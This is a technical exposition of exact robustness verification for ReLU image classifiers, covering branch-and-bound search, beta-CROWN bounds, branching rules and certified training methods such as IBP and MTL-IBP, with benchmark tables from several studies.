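Each split makes one ReLU linear in both new cases, which removes one source of error from the relaxation. After enough splits, no unstable neurons remain and the relaxation is exact, so the search always ends. Every case it examines is a node in a tree whose root is the original problem.

The two-neuron example with $c=2.5$ takes five nodes. Its true worst-case margin is 0.5, but neither CROWN nor the triangle program could prove it robust.

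| Node | Case | Bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole perturbation set | −0.5 | split on $z_1 = x_1+x_2$ |
| 2 | $z_1 \le 0$ | 0.5 | discard |
| 3 | $z_1 \ge 0$ | −0.5 | split on $z_2 = x_1-x_2$ |
| 4 | $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | 0.5 | discard |
| 5 | $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | 0.5 | discard |

At node 2, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 2, which is enough for a proof without considering the sign of $z_2$. The split does not tighten the bound at node 3, because at the input (1, 1) the first neuron's actual output is 2 and the upper line still allows 1 for the second, for a total of 3. After the second split, the sum is exactly $x_1+x_2$ at node 4 and $2x_1$ at node 5, both at most 2.

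Repeating this small network shows how the tree can grow. Suppose a network contains ten separate copies of the pair, each with its own two inputs, and the margin is a constant $C$ minus the sum of the outputs of all 20 hidden neurons. The true worst-case margin is $C-20$, but the bound at the root is $C-30$. Settling one copy takes three final cases and raises the bound by 1.

| $C$ | True worst-case margin | Copies to settle | Nodes |
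|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 6 | 1,457 |
| 20.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 118,097 |

In the last row, the search needs all 3^10 combinations of final cases. With 20 copies and the same worst-case margin of 0.5, it would need about 7 billion nodes. All three rows have the same number of unstable neurons, so the difference in search time comes entirely from how close the input is to failing.

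A verifier can also split the range of an input coordinate. For the original pair with $c=2.5$, repeatedly halving the range of $x_1$ also takes five nodes. With $c=2.01$, it takes 17, while splitting on neurons still takes five. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective for small problems with few inputs, but they consider it inadequate for large networks. Some of their rules for choosing a coordinate also require a lot of computation when there are hundreds of pixels to compare.

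### What determines the running time

Tjeng and colleagues measured five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, limiting the solver to 1,200 seconds on each image. The figures are averages per image.

| Network | Training | All ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Classes eliminated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | linear-program bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 136 s |
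| Large convolutional | linear-program bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200 | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500 | semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The first two networks have identical architectures, but the second took 39 times as long to check. It has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs, and the verifier also had to check more wrong classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The third and fifth networks have similar numbers of unstable ReLUs, though the fifth has about a hundredth as many ReLUs in total. The fifth still took almost seven times as long, and the verifier could not eliminate any of its classes in advance.

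A few difficult images account for much of the average time. On both small convolutional networks, the solver settled the median image without splitting. On the adversarially trained one, it explored 750 nodes on average, but more than 20,000 for the hardest 1% of images.

The choice of solver also affects speed. With the same encoding, checking the first network took an average of 3.5 seconds per image with the commercial solver Gurobi and 36 seconds with the open-source GLPK, which also reached the time limit on almost 4% of the images.

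Before the search starts, the verifier has to compute the range of every neuron. Tjeng and colleagues first use interval arithmetic, and solve a linear program only if the resulting interval includes both positive and negative values. They tested this and two other choices on the first network by removing them one at a time. In the table, build time is the time spent computing ranges, and solve time is the time spent searching.

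| Version | Build time | Solve time | Mean nodes | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| No intervals before the linear programs | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Ranges valid for every possible image | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| One number for both ends of a range | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3.00% |

Skipping the intervals doubled the build time but didn't change the search time, because both versions end up with equally useful ranges. In the third version, the verifier computed ranges once for all possible images, which took about an hour, and reused them for every test image. For each image, this saved about two seconds of building but added 56 seconds of searching.

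Narrower ranges speed up the search in two ways. If they show that a neuron is stable, the search never has to split on it. If the neuron remains unstable, a narrower range gives a smaller triangle, which improves the bound at every node and lets the search discard cases earlier. The verifier computes the ranges once, and they can save work at thousands of nodes.

Using one number for both ends of a range increased the build time more than a thousandfold. This is probably because the linear programs for later layers contain the same inequalities, so a loose range in one layer loosens the ranges in the next.

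A larger ε also widens the ranges, so the difficulty of a check depends on both ε and the size of the network, as Bunel and colleagues point out.

### Faster bounds

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program at every node, which is hard to do on graphics processors (GPUs). Linear bound propagation uses matrix products, so a GPU can bound many open cases at once. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) solve the dual of the triangle program with similar operations. They handle several hundred linear programs at a time on one GPU and report average verification times up to 50 times shorter than those of earlier exact verifiers.

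During a search, ordinary CROWN can't make full use of the conditions that earlier splits have added. Suppose the two-neuron network has a third hidden neuron with input $z_3 = x_1 - 0.5$. Over the whole perturbation set, $z_3$ lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the neuron is unstable. If $z_1 \le 0$ and $z_2 \le 0$, then $x_1$ can't be positive, since $z_1+z_2 = 2x_1$. The third neuron is then stable, but CROWN still treats it as unstable because it uses the full range of $x_1$.

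Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the split conditions to the formulas with non-negative multipliers β, much as a verifier can add a cutting plane. In the example,

$$z_3 \;\le\; z_3 - \beta_1 z_1 - \beta_2 z_2,$$

because neither $z_1$ nor $z_2$ is positive in this case. With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is −0.5, so the verifier knows that the neuron is off. A few steps of gradient ascent are usually enough to find useful multipliers.

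The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs, such as the case above with the extra condition $z_3 \ge 0$. In an empty case, the lower bound can rise without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier can discard the case. Plain CROWN can't recognize all empty cases, and a search based on it would still need a linear-programming solver to guarantee an exact answer.

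Wang and colleagues compare verifiers on 100 checks of a CIFAR-10 network, each concerning one wrong class, with a cutoff of one hour. The table shows some of their results. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next neuron to split.

| Bound at each node | Branching rule | Mean time | Mean number of branches | Reached the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
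| Dual of the triangle program, on a GPU | BaBSR | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% |
| Tighter than the triangle, on a GPU | BaBSR | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% |
| β-CROWN, on a GPU | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, on a GPU | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The times in the first three rows come from the methods' developers, so differences in hardware may account for part of the gap. But the first and fourth rows use the same branching rule, and β-CROWN processed about 2,250 branches per second, while the linear-programming verifier needed more than two seconds per branch. Most of the improvement came from computing each bound faster, since the search with β-CROWN was about 500 times larger.

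### Fewer cases

A good branching rule chooses neurons whose splits improve the bound. Splitting on a neuron that hardly affects the margin creates two cases that are almost as hard as the original. BaBSR, from Bunel and colleagues, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound and chooses the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB, from De Palma and colleagues, takes the top few candidates from such a ranking and computes an actual bound for each before choosing one.

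In the comparison above, changing only the rule from BaBSR to FSB reduced the number of branches by 59% and the time by 48%. The time saving can be smaller when the search is already short. On a deeper network in the same benchmark, FSB reduced the average number of branches from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds.

Tighter relaxations also reduce the number of cases, but each case takes longer to check. In the second and third rows of the table, the tighter relaxation used about a sixteenth as many branches as the triangle relaxation but still took about half as long.

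Cutting planes can help much more when they state the relation that the search would otherwise establish case by case. In the network with ten copies of the pair, the inequality $h_1+h_2 \le 2$ holds for each copy. Adding these ten inequalities raises the bound at the root from $C-30$ to $C-20$, so the verifier proves the input robust with one node instead of 118,097. This is an extreme example, because every copy has the same simple structure and the useful cuts are obvious.

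A search can also produce cuts from its own results. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample exists with neurons 1 and 2 on and neuron 3 off. In the mixed-integer encoding, every remaining counterexample must then satisfy

$$a_1 + a_2 + (1-a_3) \le 2.$$

If the proof didn't use the condition on neuron 3, the shorter inequality $a_1+a_2 \le 1$ is also valid and excludes twice as many sign combinations. The verifier can apply it in parts of the tree it hasn't reached yet. Bunel and colleagues note that Reluplex and another early verifier, Planet, already learned from failed combinations in a similar way.

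The order in which the search examines cases matters mainly for inputs that are not robust, since one counterexample ends the search. A verifier may find a counterexample sooner by starting with the case that has the lowest bound, where a negative margin seems most likely. If the input is robust, the search has to discard every case, so the order doesn't affect the size of the tree unless the search also learns cuts along the way.

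### Training and pruning networks for easier verification

Developers can also change the network itself. Tjeng and colleagues tried this on the slowest network in their comparison, which has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. They set the smallest weights to zero and rescaled the others, without further training. The upper bound in the table comes from the counterexamples that the verifier found.

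| First-layer weights removed | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.82% | 69.19% | 85.64% | 312 s |
| 50% | 95.78% | 74.75% | 85.40% | 196 s |
| 80% | 95.78% | 81.74% | 84.97% | 70 s |
| 90% | 95.07% | 81.24% | 82.03% | 22 s |

In the last three rows they also removed a quarter of the second-layer weights. Removing 80% of the first-layer weights barely affected test accuracy and raised certified accuracy by more than 12 percentage points, mainly because the verifier reached its time limit on fewer images. Removing 90% made verification faster still, but certified accuracy fell slightly. The upper bound also fell, so the network itself had probably become less robust. These proofs don't apply to the original network, because changing the weights creates a different classifier.

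Xiao and colleagues train networks to be easier to verify. Adversarial training alone, on MNIST at ε = 0.1, produced a network that was very hard to verify. Given an hour per image, the exact verifier proved the network robust on only 19% of the first 100 test images. Penalizing large weights and then removing the smallest ones raised the share to 89% of the full test set, with two minutes per image. Removing ReLUs that were almost always on or off during training raised it to 91.58%.

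They then add a penalty for unstable ReLUs. If a neuron's input lies between $l$ and $u$, the product $lu$ is negative when the neuron is unstable and positive when the whole range lies on one side of zero. The penalty is

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u),$$

which falls as the product rises. For a range from −2 to 2 the penalty is close to its maximum of 1, and it hardly changes if the range shifts a little. For a range from −0.1 to 2, a small change has an effect more than 50 times as large. Training therefore concentrates on neurons that are already close to being stable and puts little pressure on those whose sign varies widely.

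Computing exact ranges during training would take too long, so Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which labels some stable neurons as unstable but never misses an unstable one.

An MNIST network trained with a strong penalty had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without it. The solver was 65 times faster, and test accuracy was one percentage point lower. Weaker penalties made the solver 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and reduced test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These figures exclude the 4 to 10 seconds per image needed to compute ranges and set up the problem. At ε = 0.1, the solve time fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, but the whole check sped up by much less than 13 times because of this extra time.

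On CIFAR-10, the speed-up was only 1.6 to 3.7 times, and the loss of accuracy was larger:

| Dataset and ε | Penalty | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | no | 98.94% | 91.58% | 95.12% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 98.68% | 94.33% | 95.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | no | 64.64% | 45.53% | 51.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 61.12% | 45.93% | 49.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 7.09% | 31.28% |
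| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | yes | 40.45% | 20.27% | 26.78% |

In the last pair, certified accuracy nearly tripled while test accuracy fell by ten percentage points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to faster verification, which let the solver finish more proofs within two minutes. Adversarial accuracy is between 7.09% and 31.28% for the network without the penalty, and between 20.27% and 26.78% for the network with it. The second network is much easier to verify, but these results don't show which network is more robust.

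## How much does exact checking add to a cheap bound, and at what price?

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact adversarial accuracy of an MNIST classifier under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations with ε = 0.1. The exact adversarial error was 4.38%. An attack found errors on 4.11% of the test images, and the best earlier upper bound on the error was 5.82%. For a second network with the same architecture but trained for ε = 0.3, the exact error was 25.79%, compared with 22.70% under attack and an earlier upper bound of 35.03%.

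Each accuracy in the table below is 100% minus the corresponding error. Exact checking raised certified accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on the first network and by 9.2 on the second. A range means the verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on some images.

| Training | Network and ε | Earlier bound | Exact verifier | Attacked accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program bound | MNIST, small convolutional, 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 3.5 s |
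| Linear-program bound | MNIST, small convolutional, 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 7.3 s |
| Linear-program bound | MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 5.1 s |
| Linear-program bound | MNIST, small convolutional, 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 5.1 s |
| Linear-program bound | MNIST, large convolutional, 0.1 | 95.55% | 97.26–97.27% | 97.38% | 46 s |
| Linear-program bound | MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 58.02% | 75.81–75.88% | 80.30% | 99 s |
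| Adversarial | MNIST, two layers of 200, 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% | 3.7 s |
| Semidefinite bound | MNIST, one layer of 500, 0.1 | 65.23% | 69.19–85.64% | 88.49% | 312 s |
| Linear-program bound | CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 46.41% | 49.80–50.16% | 51.77% | 22 s |
| Linear-program bound | CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 21.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 23.48% | 15 s |

The exact verifier also tightened the upper bound from PGD, which on the small MNIST networks had missed counterexamples for 0.27% of the images at ε = 0.1 and for 9.76% at ε = 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the perturbation set.

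Before the exact check, the adversarial accuracy of the network trained for ε = 0.4 could have been anywhere from 37.51% to 60.78%. The true value was a little above the middle of that range. At ε = 0.2, the true value was about six sevenths of the way from the earlier lower bound to the attacked accuracy. With only the two bounds, a reader can't assume the true value is near either one.

On CIFAR-10, the exact verifier added 3.4 percentage points to the lower bound for the small network and 0.9 for the residual network, which has 107,496 ReLUs. The residual network misclassified 73% of the unaltered images, which left few robust images for any verifier to find.

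The network with one layer of 500 neurons is the only one in the table for which exact checking left a wide range of possible adversarial accuracies. The exact verifier ran out of time on 372 images that Raghunathan and colleagues' incomplete verifier had proved robust. It proved 768 images robust that the incomplete verifier had not, for a net gain of 396. Counting the proofs from both verifiers raises certified accuracy from the exact verifier's 69.19% to 72.91%.

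Exact checking of the full test set took about 10 hours on eight processors for the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics processor. The network with 500 neurons took 312 seconds per image, so the full test set would take 36 days on the same machine, although the work is easy to split among several machines.

### Why the gain depends on training

Let $\delta(x)$ be the amount by which a cheap bound falls short of the true worst-case margin $m^*_\varepsilon(x)$. The bound fails to prove a robust image when the true margin is positive but no larger than this shortfall. With unlimited time, exact checking therefore raises certified accuracy by

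$$\text{gain} = \frac{\#\{\,i : 0 < m^*_\varepsilon(x_i) \le \delta(x_i)\,\}}{N}.$$

The gain from exact checking depends on how loose the bound is and on how many images are close to failing. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections is robust when $c$ is above 2, but CROWN can prove this only above 3 and intervals only above 4. Suppose the values of $c$ in a test set are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Then 80% of the images are robust, CROWN certifies 70% and intervals certify 60%. If every $c$ is above 4, all three figures are 100%, even though the bounds are as loose as before.

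Ordinary training does not optimize the worst-case margin or the gap between that margin and its lower bound. The clearest evidence comes from Tjeng and colleagues, who took small MNIST networks whose training had not targeted any verifier and computed the smallest distance an image must move to be classified as a chosen wrong class. Averaged over 100 images, the best lower bound under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations was less than half the true distance, and the gap grew with network depth.

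How much exact checking adds to certified accuracy depends on ε. Suppose an image is robust up to 0.10, but a fast bound can prove this only up to 0.05. At ε = 0.03 the fast bound is enough, and at ε = 0.12 the image isn't robust, so exact checking adds a proof only between 0.05 and 0.10. A network with many such images could gain much certified accuracy at one ε and none at another.

**Adversarial training** raises the margin on the altered images that an attack finds. The training loss doesn't include a bound, so it doesn't push the network to be easy to bound. As a result, many images are robust but fast bounds can't prove it. Among the adversarially trained networks described earlier, exact solving added 37 points to a fast bound on Salman and colleagues' MNIST network, and branching with a tighter bound added more than 48 points on Chiu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

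But in Tjeng and colleagues' table, the gain was only 5.7 points for the adversarially trained network, which has two layers of 200 neurons and the same ε as Salman and colleagues' network. The reason for the difference isn't clear from the published figures. The size of the weights may matter, since Xiao and colleagues made adversarially trained networks much easier to verify by penalizing large weights and removing small ones.

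**Interval-bound training**, usually called IBP, computes the loss from the lower bound $m^*_\varepsilon(x) - \delta(x)$ that interval propagation gives. Training raises this bound partly by making the network more robust and partly by shrinking the shortfall $\delta(x)$. As a result, bounds that take little compute are close to the exact margin on the trained network. The CROWN-IBP variant uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the final margin.

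A bound that is too loose to check an existing network well can still be a good one to train with. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that methods based on loose interval bounds consistently outperform those that train on more precise bounds.

The drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. SABR and MTL-IBP, two newer methods, recover some of it by putting less pressure on the bounds. SABR uses PGD to find a difficult altered image and propagates intervals only through a small box around it. A setting τ gives the size of this box as a fraction of the full perturbation set's width. MTL-IBP mixes the interval-bound loss with the adversarial one:

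$$\text{loss} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}.$$

This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. A smaller α or τ loosens the bounds, so an exact verifier has to resolve more images.

### What exact checking adds on certified networks

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained published CIFAR-10 configurations of all four methods and measured each network's certified accuracy with CROWN and its accuracy under an attack. The last column gives the difference between the two accuracies, which is the most that an exact verifier could add to the CROWN bound.

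| Method | ε | Test accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Attacked accuracy | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.04% | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30 |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 46.83% | 33.13% | 35.68% | 2.55 |
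| SABR | 8/255 | 51.67% | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.30 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.34% | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73 |

The original MTL-IBP publication gives results from both kinds of verifier, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. At ε = 2/255, an incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the images and branch and bound certified 63.24%, a gain of 11.9 points. At ε = 8/255, the incomplete verifier certified 34.64% and branch and bound 35.44%, a gain of 0.8 points. At this larger ε, the retrained copy's result under CROWN was 2.3 points below the original's, so retraining the network changed the result more than exact checking did.

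The preferred training settings help explain why the gain is much smaller at the larger ε. Kaulen and colleagues searched for settings that combine good test accuracy with good certified accuracy, and they list some of the best. At ε = 2/255, the listed MTL-IBP networks use α between 0.001 and 0.002, and the SABR networks use τ between 0.012 and 0.029. At 8/255, α is between 0.216 and 0.5, and τ is between 0.305 and 0.5. A larger perturbation set widens the intervals, so training has to put more weight on the bounds to certify anything. The resulting networks resemble those from plain IBP, and exact verification adds little to the cheap bound. The search limited α to between 0.001 and 0.5, and some of the chosen values lie at those limits, so the best settings may be more extreme.

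Kaulen and colleagues also timed αβ-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN, on the networks their search selected. Each run used one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds per image. Tiny ImageNet is a set of colour photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 s | 13.7 s | 16.3 s |
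| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 s | 9.1 s | 15.1 s |
| SABR | 52.0 s | 15.5 s | 45.7 s |
| MTL-IBP | 47.4 s | 11.7 s | 37.4 s |

These are averages per image. MTL-IBP and SABR took the longest at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where Kaulen and colleagues say exact checking improves most on quickly computed bounds. In the other settings, incomplete verifiers can often certify most of the images that can be proved robust at all.

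Networks that take longer to check don't always have higher certified accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, with a cutoff of 300 seconds, MTL-IBP networks took an average of 55 seconds per image and IBP networks took 3. Kaulen and colleagues list best certified accuracies of 93.73% for MTL-IBP and 94.00% for IBP.

The time per additional proof is the total verification time divided by the number of extra images proved robust. The MTL-IBP rows are only rough estimates because they combine the gains on the original published networks with the average times that Kaulen and colleagues measured on their own networks.

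| Training and network | Images added per 10,000 | Total time | Time per added image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program bound, small MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 144 | 10 hours | 4 minutes |
| Linear-program bound, small MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 924 | 14 hours | 56 seconds |
| Linear-program bound, large MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1,779 | 274 hours | 9 minutes |
| Adversarial, MNIST, two layers of 200, ε = 0.1 | 567 | 10 hours | 65 seconds |
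| Semidefinite bound, MNIST, one layer of 500, ε = 0.1 | 396 | 868 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Linear-program bound, small CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 339 | 62 hours | 11 minutes |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 1,189 | 132 hours | 7 minutes |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 80 | 33 hours | 24 minutes |

The MTL-IBP times come from an H100 and the others from eight CPU cores, so the table doesn't show which verifier is more efficient. Of the two MTL-IBP checks, the one at ε = 8/255 took a quarter of the total time but more than three times as long per added image, because it added so few. All the totals include time spent on images that the fast bound had already proved robust.

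### Can the verifier reverse a ranking of training methods?

The choice of verifier can change which training method ranks higher, as published figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 show. The original publications report a certified accuracy of 63.24% for MTL-IBP, using branch and bound, and 52.85% for IBP, using an incomplete verifier, which puts MTL-IBP ahead by 10.4 points. With incomplete verifiers for both, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 51.35%, 1.5 points below IBP's.

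Exact checking of both networks would put MTL-IBP ahead again. The attack shows that the retrained IBP network's adversarial accuracy is at most 57.50%, 5.7 points below what branch and bound has already proved for MTL-IBP. As long as the retrained copy is close to the original, more time checking the IBP network can't close that gap. CROWN and the attack alone can't determine which network has the higher adversarial accuracy, because they give overlapping ranges of 50.09% to 68.76% for MTL-IBP and 53.21% to 57.50% for IBP.

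The choice of verifier can also change which of two architectures looks more robust. In Tjeng and colleagues' results for ε = 0.3, the earlier bound certified 64.97% for the small convolutional network and 58.02% for the large one. Exact checking showed that the small network's adversarial accuracy is 74.21% and the large one's is at least 75.81%. The large network is slightly more robust but looked much worse under the earlier bound, probably because it has more layers in which the bound can lose precision.

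Some rankings hold whichever verifier one uses. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Xiao and colleagues trained without a stability penalty had an attacked accuracy of 31.28% at ε = 8/255, so no verifier could certify more than that. Kaulen and colleagues certify 35.35% for an IBP network, which therefore ranks higher under any verifier that certifies at least as much. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that pure IBP also outperformed a strong adversarial-training baseline under attack for large perturbations on CIFAR-10. That work used shallower networks and longer training, so the result may not hold for other architectures.

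### Comparing methods over a range of trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing only one network per method can't rank the methods fairly, even with an exact verifier. Each method has settings that trade test accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers have chosen different trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network from the same search is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one.

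For each method and benchmark, they ran an automated search three times with different random seeds, training 100 networks each time. Verifying every network exactly would have taken far too long, so the search measured certified accuracy with intervals first, then tried CROWN-IBP on the images still uncertified, then CROWN on the rest. They ran αβ-CROWN only on networks on the resulting front, and where several were almost identical, they ran it on just one.

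Verification sometimes took longer than the search. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the search took about 237 hours, and verifying ten networks with αβ-CROWN took about 1,310. On Tiny ImageNet, where training is slower, the search took longer than verification for every method. For MTL-IBP, the search took about 1,577 hours, compared with 208 for verification.

The search found networks that beat most earlier published results. At ε = 2/255, SABR generally gave the best test accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, but the best listed networks differed by only 0.12 points in certified accuracy (64.49% for SABR and 64.61% for MTL-IBP). Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant because results varied by about that much between training seeds. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR again did better on test accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy.

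At ε = 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and their results were close. IBP, the oldest, was among the best when test accuracy was the priority.

Better tuning also changed the apparent lead of newer methods. *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark that retuned many of these methods, had already found that recent algorithms have a significantly smaller advantage when older ones get equally good training schedules, verification and settings. The table shows MTL-IBP's lead in percentage points, based on the highest certified accuracy listed for each method.

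| Setting | Compared with | Original publications | *CTBench* | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | IBP | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | IBP | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 8.2 | 5.6 | 8.5 |

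The clearest change is on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP shrank by more than half. On Tiny ImageNet, the lead is as large as it first appeared because the new search also improved MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues' conclusion that earlier progress was overstated therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than Tiny ImageNet.

All these figures may also be too high because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for choosing settings, nearly all the results were worse. They attribute the drop to overestimation in the earlier results. If the held-out images were also missing from training, the smaller training set could account for some of the drop.

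### How well a cheap verifier chooses between networks

Since the search relied on bounds that take little compute, Kaulen and colleagues checked whether αβ-CROWN ranked the selected networks in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
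|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SABR | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The average is 0.76, but individual values vary widely. The 1.00 for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet means little because it comes from only two networks. The fast bound nearly always ranks networks correctly at ε = 8/255, where exact checking adds little, but it is a poor guide to the best MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255. The listed networks on that front are within two points of each other, with certified accuracies between 62.82% and 64.61% under αβ-CROWN. Exact checking added almost twelve points to the original MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy. If that gain varies by even a point or two between networks, it can reorder the whole front.

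These correlations cover only networks that did well under the bounds that take little compute. The search could have dropped a network with loose bounds and high adversarial accuracy before αβ-CROWN checked it. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their analysis incomplete, but point out that the search still found networks better than the previous best.

A shorter exact search was enough to compare the finalists. On CIFAR-10, reducing the cutoff from 1,000 to 100 seconds lowered certified accuracies somewhat but left the fronts almost unchanged. At ε = 2/255, the total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are reductions by factors of about six and seven, although Kaulen and colleagues report a saving of more than tenfold. Tiny ImageNet needed a longer cutoff of 250 seconds per image, which roughly halved the total time.

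A short cutoff can bias comparisons between networks of different sizes. Kaulen and colleagues compared architectures with a 300-second cutoff and warn that this may have favoured the smaller ones, since wider networks might gain more from extra time.

They recommend that future training methods aim for networks that fast verifiers can certify, instead of relying on ever longer cutoffs to certify a few more images. This would lose little at ε = 8/255, because fast bounds already find nearly all the proofs. The choice is harder at ε = 2/255, where the original MTL-IBP network certifies slightly fewer images than the IBP network under incomplete verification but classifies 80.11% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 66.84%. A developer who selected only for certified accuracy under incomplete verification would choose the IBP network and give up 13 points of test accuracy, along with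 many robust images that only the longer search can identify.

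## What does a time limit do to the reported accuracy?

With a time limit, an exact verifier usually gives a range for adversarial accuracy instead of a single value. Suppose it proves a share $P$ of the test images robust before the cutoff, finds counterexamples for a share $C$, and leaves a share $U$ undecided. Images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation belong to $C$. Anything from none to all of the undecided images may be robust, so

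$$P \;\le\; \text{adversarial accuracy} \;\le\; P + U = 100\% - C.$$

Tjeng and colleagues write that complete verifiers with a time limit "behave like incomplete verifiers". Unlike an incomplete verifier, however, a complete one can settle more images if it gets more time.

The width of the range depends on the solver as well as the network. Tjeng and colleagues ran the same encoding with three solvers on the small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1. The last row combines the earlier incomplete bound with the PGD attack.

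| Method | Certified accuracy | Upper bound | Undecided images | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 95.62% | 95.62% | 0 | 3.5 s |
| Cbc | 95.18% | 95.70% | 52 | 19 s |
| GLPK | 92.70% | 96.50% | 380 | 36 s |
| Incomplete bound and PGD | 94.18% | 95.89% | 171 | not given |

With the GLPK solver, the exact verifier proved fewer images robust than the incomplete verifier and found fewer counterexamples than PGD. The incomplete verifier and PGD need less computation, and together they gave a range for the adversarial accuracy that was less than half as wide as the exact verifier's.

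Gurobi settled every image, including those that Cbc and GLPK did not. It found that 44 of the 52 images Cbc left unsettled (85%) were robust, as were 292 of the 380 that GLPK left unsettled (77%).

### Why a stopped search can do worse than a single bound

If a branch-and-bound search stops with even one case open, the image is undecided, however many cases the search has already discarded.

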